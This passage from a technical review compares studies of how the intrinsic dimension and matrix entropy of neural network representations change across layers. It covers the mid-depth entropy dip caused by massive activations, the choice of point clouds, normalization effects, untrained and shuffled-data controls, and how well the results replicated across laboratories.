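The original 100 directions are still there, but the PR has fallen by 96%. The exponential of the matrix entropy, e^S, falls from 100 to 20, while the number of principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance falls only from 90 to 81. A nearest-neighbour estimate should also change little, because a point's nearest neighbours will mostly be points with similar values in the new direction.

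A large value in one coordinate affects distances and covariance only if it differs between points. If every point has the value 1,000 in that coordinate, the coordinate adds nothing to the distance between any two points. It adds nothing to the covariance either, because centring subtracts the average, which is also 1,000. But if a fraction q of the points have the value m and the rest have zero, the coordinate has a variance of q(1 − q)m², which centring does not remove.

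With values like those in LLaMA2-7B, one token can account for most of the variance in a prompt. If only the first of 1,000 tokens has an activation of 2,600, the coordinate with that activation has a variance of about 6,750. A median magnitude of 0.2 suggests a standard deviation of about 0.3 in each of the other 4,095 coordinates, so their combined variance is about 370. The first token then accounts for about 95% of the total variance, and the PR is about 1.1 however the other 999 tokens are arranged.

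The same token has almost no effect on TwoNN. It is too far away to be among the nearest neighbours of any other token. Its own two nearest neighbours are almost equally far from it, so its log ratio is close to zero. Including it would raise an estimate of 20 to about 20.02.

### The mid-depth dip in matrix entropy

In *The Shape of Learning*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) reported an early sign of the dip. They pooled tokens from Wikipedia text into batches of at least 4,096, centred them, and measured the share of variance along the largest principal component. In every text-generating model they examined, including versions of OPT, Llama 2 and Falcon, this share was highest in the middle layers. In BERT and similar models, which read text in both directions, it was fairly even across layers. If this share is p₁, the PR cannot exceed 1/p₁², so a share of 0.9 limits the PR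 to about 1.2. The PR therefore tends to dip in the layers where the share peaks.

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, measured matrix entropy over the tokens of each prompt separately. It dipped strongly in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, stayed high in BERT, and varied less in Mamba, which does not use attention. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the dip was stronger in the larger ones. Skean and colleagues suggested that training a model to predict the next token leads it to discard detail in the middle layers.

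They also measured entropy at several points inside each layer. It fell markedly where the layer adds its result to the existing representation, while the outputs before that addition often showed only mild compression. They took this as a sign that the additions filter out noise. The drop also fits a simpler explanation, which is that massive activations persist in the existing representation and lower its entropy.

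Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, make the case for that explanation with a proof and an intervention. Let M be the squared length of the first token's representation and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The proof is short:

1. For any direction, project every token onto it and add up the squared projections. The largest total that any direction can give is the first eigenvalue (here without centring).
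2. Try the direction of the first token. That token contributes M, and the others contribute αR, where α is between zero and one and measures how well they line up with it.
3. The first eigenvalue is therefore at least M + αR, and its share of the total is at least (M + αR) / (M + R).

When M is much larger than R, this share is close to one and the entropy is close to zero. Suppose there are 100 mutually perpendicular tokens, and one is 1,000 times as long as each of the others. Then e^S is 1.0015, compared with 100 if all the tokens had the same length. If the other 99 tokens were spread over only five directions, e^S would be 1.0012. At the bottom of such a dip, we can therefore learn almost nothing about the other tokens from the entropy.

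Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured six models on 7,500 mathematics problems. Entropy fell at the layers where the length of the first token's vector rose sharply, and the layer-to-layer changes in entropy and length had a correlation of about −0.9. In Gemma 7B, the other tokens' vectors became shorter instead, which has the same effect on the ratio of M to R. Near the end of the networks, the other tokens' vectors grew longer and entropy recovered.

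The intervention prevented the first layer of Llama 3 8B from creating the massive activation on the first token. The entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, massive activations form in more than one stage. Blocking one stage weakened the dip, and blocking all of them removed it.

The units of these values are unclear, because the paper gives them in bits but labels the curves "normalized entropy". An entropy of 0.5 bits would correspond to only 1.4 equal directions, which is still extreme compression. If 0.5 instead means half of the maximum entropy, it would correspond to about ten equal directions for a prompt of 100 tokens, which fits better with the claim that the intervention removed the compression.

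This is strong evidence that massive activations cause the dip, but the intervention changes the model as well as the measurement. In an unaltered model, many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token. In the altered Llama 3 they no longer did, which changes what the other tokens receive through attention. Calculating the entropy of an unaltered model without the first token would separate the two effects.

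The dip also appears in more recent models. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) reports that entropy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is high at the first layer, drops sharply, and then climbs to a peak around layer 27. Qwen3-4B-Instruct shows a similar fall and rise. The immediate drop in Llama is consistent with the intervention, which had to target the first layer.

### Which tokens make up the point cloud

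Studies of language models build their point clouds in at least four ways, and a massive activation affects each of them differently.

Cheng and colleagues, who found a peak in GRIDE estimates, used only the last token of each passage, so the first token's massive activation had no direct effect on their estimates. Each token in these models receives information only from the tokens before it, so only the last one can reflect the whole passage. The model also uses the last token to predict the next word. Lengthening the passages from 20 words to 128 gave very similar results for Pythia and OPT.

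In models such as Mistral-7B, last tokens can have massive activations of their own, because a passage cut at an arbitrary point may end in a comma or in "of". If only some last tokens had them, the PR and the entropy would drop in the middle layers. But Schulte and Rügamer found a hump in the entropy of Mistral's last tokens, so this effect was probably weak in their sample.

A second option is to use the average of each prompt's tokens as a point. Skean and colleagues call the entropy of these points "dataset entropy". Averaging divides the first token's massive activation by the number of tokens. If all prompts have the same length, the result is nearly the same for every prompt, and centring removes most of it. When lengths differ, a value of 2,600 adds 52 to the average of a 50-token prompt but 5.2 to the average of a 500-token prompt, so prompt length could become one of the largest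 sources of variance.

The other two options keep every token, either from one prompt at a time or pooled from many. Both mix tokens that have massive activations with tokens that don't, so centring can't remove the difference between them. The dip in entropy appears in clouds of tokens from single prompts, and the peak in the largest component's share appears in pooled tokens.

Entropy can rise for last tokens and fall for whole prompts in the same model because the two are computed on different clouds of points. The dip for whole prompts therefore doesn't contradict the hump in last-token clouds. The hump would still be in doubt if every measure of whole prompts showed a dip, but nearest-neighbour estimates don't show one.

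### Nearest-neighbour profiles within a prompt

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) estimated the dimension of the token representations separately for each prompt. The prompts were the first 1,024 tokens of 2,244 texts, and the models were Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B. The main estimator was GRIDE with the second and fourth nearest neighbours. For Llama, the paper also used two other small-neighbourhood estimators, one based on all the distances among a point's neighbours and the other on the shapes those neighbours form.

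The estimated dimension peaked in the early to middle layers, and all three estimators gave qualitatively similar profiles. In OPT the peak came later, around layer 20, where Cheng and colleagues also found it for last tokens.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also measured Llama 3 8B and Pythia 6.9B, using all the tokens of a prompt. Their texts were different, but they found similar dips on code, prose and mathematics, so the choice of text is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The difference in measures is a better explanation, because one extreme token can dominate the covariance of the whole prompt but supplies only one of 1,024 distance ratios.

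| Point cloud | Linear measures | Nearest-neighbour estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last token of each prompt | Entropy rises, then falls | Rise, then fall |
| All tokens of one prompt | Entropy falls, then recovers | Rise, then fall |
| Tokens pooled from many texts | Largest component's share peaks mid-depth | Razzhigaev and colleagues report only averages over layers |

The two humps differ in height. Viswanathan and colleagues typically estimate a dimension of about 10 for the tokens of a single prompt and about 40 for last tokens from many prompts. They attribute the difference to the tokens of one prompt being more closely related in meaning than the last tokens of unrelated texts. Shuffling the tokens also has opposite effects on the two sets.

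The angles between representations also depend on which tokens are compared. The average cosine similarity between last tokens from different prompts hardly changes with depth, but Schulte and Rügamer note that Viswanathan and colleagues, in an earlier version of their work, found that similarity between tokens of the same prompt increases with depth in Llama. These results can both be right, because tokens in the same prompt share context.

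The within-prompt estimates also have a weakness, because TwoNN and GRIDE assume that points are independent, while the tokens of a text depend on one another. Viswanathan and colleagues checked the assumption of constant density on a few prompts and found that it typically held for about the first 20 neighbours. This supports using the second and fourth neighbours, but it does not test independence.

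Repeated words are the clearest case of dependence. In Llama, Mistral and Pythia, information about position enters only through attention, so every copy of a word in a prompt starts with the same representation. The distance between two copies is zero before the first layer, and the ratio of a point's distances to its two nearest neighbors may be undefined. The copies then move apart as attention adds different context to each. Last-token clouds have the same problem, because many passages end in the same common words. Part of the early rise in intrinsic dimension may therefore come from points that started in the same place and then separated. That would be a real change in the cloud, but it would not require the model to have formed abstract features.

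### Centring, scaling and unit length

Researchers can rescale representations before measuring them, and each method affects the estimators differently:

| Operation | Nearest-neighbour estimates | Linear measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centring (subtracting the cloud's average) | No effect | Large effect if the average is far from zero |
| Scaling each coordinate to a variance of one | Can change | Can change |
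| Scaling each representation to a length of one | Can change | Can change |

Centring matters most when the representations all point in roughly the same direction. In Pythia-6.9B, the last-token representations that Schulte and Rügamer measured had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. If these representations have similar lengths, about 80% of their total squared length lies along their shared average. Without centring, the PR could not exceed 1/0.8², or about 1.6, and any hump would be almost invisible. In Llama and Mistral, where the similarity was about 0.2, the limit is about 25.

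Schulte and Rügamer centred the representations before computing entropy, so their hump does not depend on the shared average. Skean et al. and Queipo-de-Llano et al. define entropy without a centring step. Centring alone would probably not remove the dip they found, since the pattern that Razzhigaev et al. found in pooled tokens was still present after centring. Razzhigaev et al. also set out to study the effect of centring, but their results section does not compare the profiles with and without it.

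Scaling each coordinate to the same variance would reduce the influence of outlier features. Suppose 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates have equal variance. If the standard deviation of ten of them grows tenfold, the PR falls from 4,096 to about 250, and scaling restores it. But scaling also enlarges coordinates that hardly vary. It would turn the long rectangle from the earlier example into a square and so raise its TwoNN estimate.

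Scaling each coordinate also doesn't stop a high-variance direction from dominating if it is spread over many coordinates. Added brightness, for example, would still dominate after each pixel was scaled. Whitening would prevent this by equalizing the variance in every direction, but the PR would then equal the number of directions with nonzero variance, so it could no longer measure how evenly the variance was originally spread.

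The GRIDE profiles from Cheng and colleagues, Schulte and Rügamer, and Viswanathan and colleagues all use the stored activations without scaling their coordinates, so their agreement is not evidence that the hump would survive scaling.

Giving every representation the same length would help test both the dip and the hump. In the example with 100 perpendicular tokens, it would raise e^S from 1.0015 back to 100. Skean and colleagues' measurements inside each layer come close to this test. The models normalize the tokens before attention, which gives them similar lengths, and the entropy showed only mild compression before the layer added its result to the running sum.

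The test would show whether differences in length contribute to the hump's rise. Schulte and Rügamer measured lengths and angles separately, but did not estimate dimension for representations of equal length. If the hump remained at equal length, it would have to come from the angles. Scaling to equal length removes at most one degree of freedom, but it can change the estimate by much more than one because it can change which points are neighbours.

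Standardizing the koala photographs, as Huang and colleagues did, is an example of such a large change, because it gives all the pictures the same length. But the photographs were inputs, so the size of the change may be different in hidden layers.

### The jump at the last layer

Many language models apply a final normalization before they predict the next word. The usual method, LayerNorm, treats each representation separately:

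1. Subtract the average of the representation's own coordinates.
2. Divide by their standard deviation.
3. Multiply each coordinate by a learned factor and add a learned constant.

The first two steps give all representations about the same length, and the learned factors then stretch some coordinates more than others. The same learned constants are added to every input's representation, so they cancel in distances and in centred covariance. A common variant, RMSNorm, does not subtract the mean.

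Schulte and Rügamer report that this step drastically alters the last layer. The average length of the representations jumps in Llama and Mistral and drops sharply in Pythia. The average cosine similarity falls, most of all in Pythia. They left the last layer out of most of their plots investigating the causes of the profile and put the full curves in an appendix.

Normalization changes the average length, which does not affect nearest-neighbour estimates, but it also removes differences in length and stretches coordinates unevenly, and either of these can affect them. The last point on a profile may therefore differ from the one before it because of the normalization, even if the network's final layer barely changed the shape of the cloud. Schulte and Rügamer do not report a profile without the final normalization, so the size of its effect on the estimated dimension is unknown.

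Cheng et al. and Viswanathan et al. took their representations from values stored by the same software library, so their last points may include the final normalization too. This can't explain the main peaks, which come well before the last layer, but it could create or hide a change in dimension at the end. To check for this, a researcher could record the last layer's output before the final normalization, or apply the same kind of normalization to every layer. The second option has some appeal because each layer computes with normalized values.

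## Controls with untrained networks and scrambled data

Researchers can test whether the estimator or the architecture alone produces the hump by replacing the trained weights with random ones, or the data with nonsense. These controls keep the estimator and the layer widths the same, so if the hump disappears, neither can be its whole cause.

If a control removes the hump, the hump must depend on something the network learned or on structure in the data, but it need not reflect a change in manifold dimension. In the earlier example, two layers turned a long rectangle into a square and then a thin strip, which made the estimated dimension rise and fall. An untrained network that preserved the rectangle's proportions would give an estimate of about 1.1 at every layer. The hump would disappear, even though the true dimension is two at every layer of both networks.

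The published controls affect different parts of the profile:

| Control | Rise | Height of the peak | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random weights, VGG-16 | Absent | No peak | Absent |
| Random weights, small ResNet, local estimate | Continues through nearly all layers | No peak | Absent |
| Random weights, small ResNet, global estimate | Present | Lower | Present |
| Shuffled labels, handwritten digits | Not tested | Not tested | Replaced by growth |
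| Shuffled text, last tokens | Much weaker | Much lower | Much weaker |
| Shuffled tokens within a prompt | Present | Higher | Present |

### Random weights in VGG-16

Ansuini and colleagues found nearly flat TwoNN profiles in two networks with random weights, VGG-16 and a version of it adapted to the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Training greatly raised the estimated dimension in the early and intermediate layers and lowered it in the last hidden layer, so training produced both the rise and the fall in this architecture.

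They explain the flat profile by saying that each random layer acts roughly like a rotation, so it preserves the low estimated dimension of the input. This fits their explanation of the rise in trained networks, where early layers remove irrelevant variation such as brightness. The weights of a random filter rarely sum to zero, so brightness passes through it and the cloud of images stays stretched. We would therefore expect a flat profile in untrained networks if the rise in trained networks came from a change in the cloud's proportions.

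The comparison with a rotation is only approximate, however. A wide random weight matrix nearly preserves the ratios between distances, but ReLU doesn't. Suppose two inputs have the same length and form an angle θ. After a very wide random layer with ReLU and no biases, the cosine of the angle between them is

[sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π

A random ReLU layer shrinks large distances slightly more than small ones, so the ratio of a point's two neighbour distances moves closer to one and the dimension estimate rises. The rise is about 2% per layer for neighbours about 10° apart. For neighbours 50° to 60° apart, it is about 15%, similar to the factor of 1.16 that Recanatesi and colleagues reported for ReLU steps. Each layer also reduces the angles, so the effect weakens with depth. A stack of random layers can therefore produce a gradual rise without learning.

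### Random weights in smaller networks

Recanatesi and colleagues found a rise in untrained networks. Before training, the local estimate of intrinsic dimension in their small ResNet for CIFAR-10 increased almost monotonically with depth. In their network for clothing images, convolutional layers tended to raise the local estimate and fully connected layers to lower it. Since the convolutional layers come first in that network, part of its rise and fall was probably present before training.

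In both networks, training raised the local estimate only slightly in the early layers and lowered it significantly in the final ones. Training therefore contributed more to the fall than to the rise.

In the ResNet, however, the global estimate, which uses distances along chains of neighbours, already rose and fell across the layers before training. Training increased it at every layer but kept that shape. Recanatesi and colleagues suggest that an untrained ResNet extracts mainly local features, which affect the global shape of the point cloud only after training. Because the global hump was there before training, its presence in this network can't be evidence of learning, although its increase in height can be.

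Several differences between the two studies fail to explain why one found a flat profile and the other a rise:

- **Data.** Both studies include CIFAR-10.
- **Estimator.** Both use the nearest-neighbour method of Facco and colleagues for the local estimate.
- **Separate categories.** Recanatesi and colleagues measured each category separately, but so did Ansuini and colleagues in their main experiment with VGG-16.

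Architecture is a better candidate explanation. The ResNet is convolutional almost to the end, while VGG-16 has several fully connected layers. The two networks may also have started from different kinds of random weights. According to the formula for random ReLU layers, the angles between neighbouring images matter too, and measuring these angles in both networks would test whether they explain the difference.

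Part of the disagreement may also come from how the results were plotted. Ansuini and colleagues drew the untrained VGG-16 profile on an axis that extends to 400, because the same plot shows PCA counts. The dimensions in the other study are on the order of ten, and a rise from 10 to 20 would look almost flat on that axis. This explanation is weaker for Ansuini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 plot, whose axis extends only to 60.

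The disagreement matters less for large classifiers than for small ones. If intrinsic dimension rises by about ten in an untrained network, that could explain much of the rise in the networks that Recanatesi and colleagues studied, but little of a peak above 100. Most of the peak's height in VGG-16 seems to depend on training.

An untrained network's representations also still reflect the images, so the network is not a control free of structure. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared randomly initialized versions of 79 architectures at the layer before the output. The untrained networks shared dimensions with one another far more than expected by chance, though these dimensions differed strongly from the ones that trained networks share. A hump in intrinsic dimension in an untrained network could therefore reflect real structure in the images,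 and would not by itself show that the estimator is wrong.

### Shuffled labels

Training on random labels separates the effect of training from the effect of learning something that applies to new data. Ansuini and colleagues trained their small handwritten-digit network on randomly reassigned labels. It learned every training label but did no better than chance on new images. The estimated dimension grew considerably in the second half of the network, and at the output it almost reached the maximum the layer's width allows. With the correct labels, the estimate had decreased steadily.

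This is good evidence that the fall depends on what the network has to learn, since neither the architecture nor training in itself was enough to produce one. A plausible reason is that two nearly identical sevens can have different random labels, so the network has to separate them instead of bringing them together. The experiment can't test the rise, because intrinsic dimension didn't rise in this network even with correct labels. The experiment also used only one small network, and the training settings differed between the two sets of labels.

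The location of the change agrees with other work on random labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then retrained on new images. Training on random labels first could speed up the retraining, but under some conditions it hurt performance because the later layers had become too specialized. If early layers learn reusable features even from random labels, the labels should mostly affect the second half of the profile.

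*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022) reports that shuffling the labels of CIFAR-10 gave a ResNet class manifolds of lower dimension. A class manifold in that study is the set of possible input images that the network confidently assigns to one class. This result doesn't conflict with the opposite effect in representations, because random labels could make those regions of the input space thinner while spreading out the representations of actual images.

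### Shuffled text and last tokens

For language models, the usual scrambled data are texts with their words in random order. Shuffling keeps the frequency of each word but destroys grammar and meaning.

Cheng and colleagues shuffled their three text collections and measured the last token of each 20-word sequence, as they had for ordinary text. The estimated intrinsic dimension stayed low across the layers of all five models. Shuffling mainly affects the peak, and therefore most of the rise and fall.

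Choosing the neighbourhood scale separately for shuffled text is unlikely to explain its lower estimates. On Wikipedia text, the neighbours used for shuffled text were never more distant in rank than those used for ordinary text. That should have raised the estimates for shuffled text, yet they were still low.

A second experiment avoids the problem by using TwoNN for both kinds of text. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) generated 17-word sentences from a fixed template, with 50 possible words for each category. They measured the last token of 10,000 sentences at a time in Pythia models of several sizes, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Shuffling the words sharply lowered the TwoNN estimate but raised the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance.

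Lee and colleagues conclude that the nonlinear estimate reflects meaning and the linear one reflects superficial variety. Their template may explain at least part of the contrast more simply. In the ordinary sentences, the last word is always an occupation. After shuffling, it can be any word in the sentence, and this greater variety could raise the PCA count by itself. The sequences from Cheng and colleagues don't have this problem, because they end at arbitrary points in the text, so shuffling hardly changes which words come last. The nearest-neighbour estimate collapses in both experiments, and the collapse is probably real because the experiments have different weaknesses.

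Lee and colleagues also used the template to vary the number of independent choices in a sentence. They drew words one at a time or in fixed groups of two, three or four, which gave 12, 6, 4 or 3 choices. More choices gave higher estimates at every layer. But in trained models, the estimates for 12 and 3 choices differed by about 25, although the number of choices differed by only 9. So the estimate doesn't measure the number of choices directly. This isn't surprising, since choosing one of 50 words can move a representation in many directions.

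### The profile during training

Pythia's developers published copies of the models from many stages of training, so researchers can follow how the profile develops. Cheng and colleagues report that untrained models have no peak. Between step 512 and the end of training at step 143,000, the estimates for Pythia-6.9B grew at all layers and the profile became more sharply peaked.

The neighbourhood scale changed here too. For two of the text collections, Cheng and colleagues used the fourth neighbour as the nearer of the two neighbours at step 512, and the 32nd or 64th at later steps. Closer neighbours usually give higher estimates, so this choice probably made the growth in dimension look smaller than it was.

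On the template sentences, however, Lee and colleagues found that the TwoNN estimate fell sharply before about step 1,000, and that its distribution across the layers then changed. Performance on language tasks began to improve at around the same step. The two studies used different text and neighbourhood scales, so their results may not conflict, but a comparison that starts at step 512 could miss much of the early fall.

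Early in training, shuffled sentences with 12 independent choices had much higher dimension estimates than those with 3. By about step 1,000 this gap had nearly closed, while the gap for ordinary sentences persisted. The collapse of the gap for shuffled sentences therefore depends on learned weights, and disordered text doesn't produce it through the estimator or architecture alone.

### Shuffled tokens within a prompt

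Shuffling has the opposite effect when all the tokens of one prompt make up the point cloud. Viswanathan and colleagues divided each prompt of 1,024 tokens into blocks and shuffled them, reducing the block size in steps from 256 tokens to single tokens. In a prompt that they tested at every level, the peak rose with each increase in disorder. In Llama-3-8B, averaged over all 2,244 prompts, fully shuffled text had a higher peak than ordinary text but kept the rise and fall. Two other nearest-neighbour estimators gave the same result.

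A separate test used Wikipedia text with the word order kept and 10% to 100% of the words replaced with random ones. The intrinsic dimension estimate, averaged over all layers, increased with the share of replaced words, and even 10% had a clear effect. The increase therefore does not require disordered grammar.

The contrast with last tokens also appears within one group's data. When Viswanathan and colleagues took 20-token sequences from their own prompts and measured only the last tokens, ordinary text had a more prominent peak than shuffled text, as Cheng and colleagues had found. The tokens of an ordinary prompt are related in meaning, which keeps the dimension of their cloud low, and shuffling weakens that relation. Estimates also tend to be higher for prompts that are harder for a model to predict, and shuffled text is very hard to predict.

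These controls imply that the hump in last-token clouds depends on meaningful text but the hump within a prompt does not, so meaning can't be the general cause of the profile in language models. Copies of a repeated word still move apart in shuffled text, which could produce the early rise but would not explain the later fall. Running the same shuffled prompts through an untrained Llama would show whether the hump that survives shuffling needs trained weights.

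## Which results replicated across laboratories and estimators

More than ten studies have plotted intrinsic dimension against depth, and most report that it rises and then falls. Many of these studies share authors, software, pretrained networks or estimators, so they amount to fewer than ten independent tests.

Three recent studies widen the range of networks. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) measured 28 language models on multiple-choice questions, and *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) measured six smaller ones on Wikipedia text. *EVA* (Scienta Team, Paris, 2026) introduces a biological model whose encoder, EVA-RNA, processes gene-expression data rather than images or text.

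| Study | Research group | Networks | Points in each estimate | Estimator | Shape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ansuini and colleagues | SISSA, Trieste | 14 image classifiers | 450 photographs of one category | TwoNN | Rise, then fall |
| Recanatesi and colleagues | University of Washington | 2 small image classifiers | Images of one category | TwoNN, chain distances | Rise, then fall |
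| Valeriani and colleagues | Area Science Park and SISSA, Trieste | 3 protein and 3 image transformers | About 6,300 proteins or 22,500 images | TwoNN | Early peak, then a plateau and late rise (proteins) or often a second peak (images) |
| Cheng and colleagues | Pompeu Fabra, Barcelona, with Trieste | 5 language models | Last tokens of 10,000 passages | GRIDE | Peak, then a second one, usually smaller |
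| Viswanathan and colleagues | Area Science Park, Trieste | 4 language models | 1,024 tokens of one prompt | GRIDE and two others | Rise, then fall |
| Chun and colleagues | Harvard and Flatiron Institute | Llama 3 | Last tokens of about 48 sentences per language | Corrected PR | Rise, then fall |
| Joshi and colleagues | IIT Kanpur | 28 language models | Last tokens of 872 to 7,600 questions | TwoNN, MLE, GRIDE | Hump in each layer's update, smoother curve in the representation |
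| Schulte and Rügamer | LMU Munich | 3 language models, 7 vision models | Last tokens of 10,000 passages, or photographs | TwoNN, MLE, GRIDE, entropy | Rise, then fall |
| Mabrok | Qatar University | 6 language models | About 1,800 tokens from many passages | TwoNN, MLE | Rise, then fall |
| *EVA* | Scienta, Paris | EVA-RNA | One vector per gene-expression sample | TwoNN, PCA | Strong compression at the end |

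### How independent the studies are

Alessandro Laio of SISSA, a research institute in Trieste, helped devise both TwoNN and GRIDE. He also co-wrote the studies by Ansuini and colleagues, Valeriani and colleagues, and Cheng and colleagues. The two transformer studies used DADApy, a software library written by Laio, Doimo and others, so a mistake in its code could affect both. Such a mistake could not affect the 2019 measurements, for which Ansuini and colleagues released their own code three years before the DADApy paper.

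A bigger limitation is that the studies share networks. Schulte and Rügamer measured four convolutional classifiers that Huang and colleagues also measured, and all four are among the 14 from 2019. The results confirm that other people can reproduce the curves, but they are not evidence about newly trained networks. At least four of the studies in the table measured the language model Pythia-6.9B along with versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

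Agreement between estimators can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Joshi and colleagues found similar trends with TwoNN, GRIDE and two versions of MLE that use different averaging rules. All four estimators use ratios of distances to neighbours, so their agreement mainly shows that the trends hold across a narrow range of neighbourhood scales. The farthest neighbour any of them uses is the 40th, which in 20 dimensions is only about 16% farther away than the second.

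For image classifiers, the best replication is the other 2019 study, by Recanatesi and colleagues, which shares no authors with the Trieste group's work. They trained their own networks and found the hump both with TwoNN and with distances along chains of neighbours, but they studied only two small networks. For language models, the evidence that doesn't rely on neighbour ratios comes from the participation ratio in Llama 3 and the matrix entropy in three other models. Both measures summarize the covariance matrix of a model's representations, so they count as one additional method.

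### The early rise

The early rise is the best-replicated part of the profile. Laboratories in Trieste, Washington and Munich all found it in image classifiers, and several groups found it in language models.

AlexNet is a partial exception because its intrinsic dimension rises less than that of the VGG and ResNet classifiers. Ansuini and colleagues plotted AlexNet's curve separately for koalas, butterflies and five dog breeds. The seven curves had broadly the same shape, so the weak rise is not the result of averaging curves that peak at different layers.

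Neither the network for handwritten digits nor the one trained on the artificial Random Hierarchy Model showed a rise. Both were small, but so were the networks in which Recanatesi and colleagues found a rise, so size alone probably isn't the reason. The data are a more likely explanation, since the rise and fall appeared once the digits varied in brightness.

Mabrok measured layer-by-layer nearest-neighbour profiles in language models for tokens pooled from many texts, which earlier studies had not done. In all six models, the TwoNN estimate started at a moderate value, peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the output. Mabrok calls this shape an hourglass, although it is the same rise and fall that others call a hunchback. The MLE estimates agreed from layer 1 onwards but were inflated at layer 0, the token vectors before any processing. Mabrok excluded layer 0 when reporting the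 peaks, and including it may make the MLE curve begin with a fall.

Joshi and colleagues measured 28 models, but their results are less direct support for the rise than they may seem. In each layer, they measured both the update that the final stage adds to the representation and the representation after the addition. Only the update showed a clear hump, and only in settings where the model answered well above chance. The representation changed more smoothly, and often more steadily in one direction. Cheng and colleagues and Schulte and Rügamer found their humps in the representation, so their curves and the update curves measure different things.

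The prompts may explain why the representation behaved differently. Every multiple-choice prompt ends with "Answer:", so the last tokens start with the same content, and their early differences come almost entirely from what attention has copied from the rest of the prompt. Passages cut off at arbitrary points end in many different words, so their point cloud starts with a different shape. Measuring both kinds of prompt in one model, with the same estimator, would test this.

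### The late fall

Intrinsic dimension falls towards the output in every trained image classifier in these studies, including AlexNet and the small digit network trained with correct labels. The fall is therefore even more consistent than the rise in classifiers.

In transformers, the estimate falls after the first peak but often stops falling before the output. Valeriani and colleagues measured three sizes of ESM-2, a model that learns to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. In each, the estimate peaked in the first third of the layers and dropped to between 5 and 7. It stayed there for more than half of the network, then climbed back to about its value at the input. Four other protein models showed the same three phases.

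Valeriani and colleagues attribute the final climb to the training task. A classifier can discard everything about a photograph except its category, but a model that has to restore missing amino acids needs the details of the sequence again at the end. In Image GPT (iGPT), which learns to predict the next pixel of an image, they also found that the estimated intrinsic dimension at the output was close to that at the input.

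The training task can't be the whole explanation. EVA-RNA also learns by filling in masked values, yet *EVA* reports strong compression at the end of the network. In layer 29, the variance is spread over several principal components, but in layer 31 the first component has 97.5% of it, so the participation ratio there can't exceed about 1.05. This doesn't directly contradict the protein results, because one direction can dominate the variance while the nearest-neighbour estimate stays high. The point clouds also differ, since EVA-RNA has a special token that summarizes the whole sample, whereas Valeriani and colleagues averaged all the tokens of each protein.

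The rise and the fall also develop at different times during training, which is a good reason to judge them separately. In the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, the early peak had formed by step 10,000 of 500,000, while the remaining layers had changed little. The plateau sank to low values between steps 10,000 and 30,000. In the largest iGPT, the curve was flat before training, the first peak appeared early, and the dip in the layers after it deepened later.

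Results for language models are mixed. In the six that Mabrok measured, the MLE estimate ended at roughly half to two-thirds of its peak. Larger models often have another peak before the output.

### One peak or several

A single peak is common but not universal. The smallest iGPT had one, shaped much like an image classifier's. The two larger versions had a second, shallower peak near the end of the network, which in the largest model appeared only late in training. Valeriani and colleagues also ran Llama-2-70B on sentences from film reviews and found three peaks.

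Cheng and colleagues found a second peak towards the end of each of the five language models they studied. It was usually lower than the first, but just as high in OLMo-7B. They did not analyse these second peaks, and their account of how language models process text concerns the first.

Two laboratories tested GPT-2 XL, and neither found a second peak like iGPT's. Valeriani and colleagues used film reviews, while Mabrok used Wikipedia text and found a single rise and fall. Results for OPT and Pythia are less consistent. Mabrok found one peak in versions with up to 1.3 billion parameters, while Cheng and colleagues found two in versions with nearly seven billion. Model size could explain this, since iGPT's second peak also appears only in larger models. But the methods also differed, because Mabrok used every token, while Cheng and colleagues used only the last token of each passage and estimated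 dimension from more distant neighbours.

### What happens at the peak

The two groups that studied transformers most closely disagree about where in the profile the most meaningful representations occur. Valeriani and colleagues found them just after the peak, where the estimate is low. For each photograph, they measured the share of its 30 nearest neighbours that showed the same category. In the largest iGPT, this share was highest, at 35%, near the dip after the first peak. For each protein, they measured the share of its ten nearest neighbours that were distant evolutionary relatives. This share was about 80% on the low plateau and about 40% in the last hidden layer.

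Cheng and colleagues found the change during the peak itself. They trained a small classifier on the representations at each layer to detect, for example, two swapped words or two clauses in an implausible order. Accuracy generally reached or came close to its maximum within the peak and changed little afterwards. Over the same layers, the representations lost superficial information such as sentence length.

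Differences in method may explain much of this disagreement, as Cheng and colleagues suggest. A trained classifier can find information that occupies only a few directions of the cloud, but neighbours tend to share a category only when the category strongly affects the distances between points. The relevant information could therefore appear during the peak and dominate the distances only after the other variation has shrunk.

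The results of Joshi and colleagues fit that order of events. On science questions, accuracy increased most sharply after the peak in the updates. They treat this as a correlation and don't claim that the compression causes the answer. In the larger Pythia models doing arithmetic, accuracy instead began to rise immediately after the estimate reached a low point.

### The depth of the peak

The relative depth of the peak replicated well within families of networks, but no single value fits them all. In VGG and ResNet classifiers, the peak lies at a relative depth of 0.2 to 0.4, and in the protein and image transformers the first peak is in about the same range. Four of the five language models that Cheng and colleagues measured were in their high-dimensional phase from about 0.2 to 0.6 of their depth. In the fifth, OPT-6.7B, the phase lasted from about 0.5 to 0.7.

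The position of the peak seems stable for a given language model. The peak started at nearly the same layer for novels, Wikipedia articles and a general mixture of text. Viswanathan and colleagues also found the late peak in OPT, so it is probably a property of the model rather than of one measurement.

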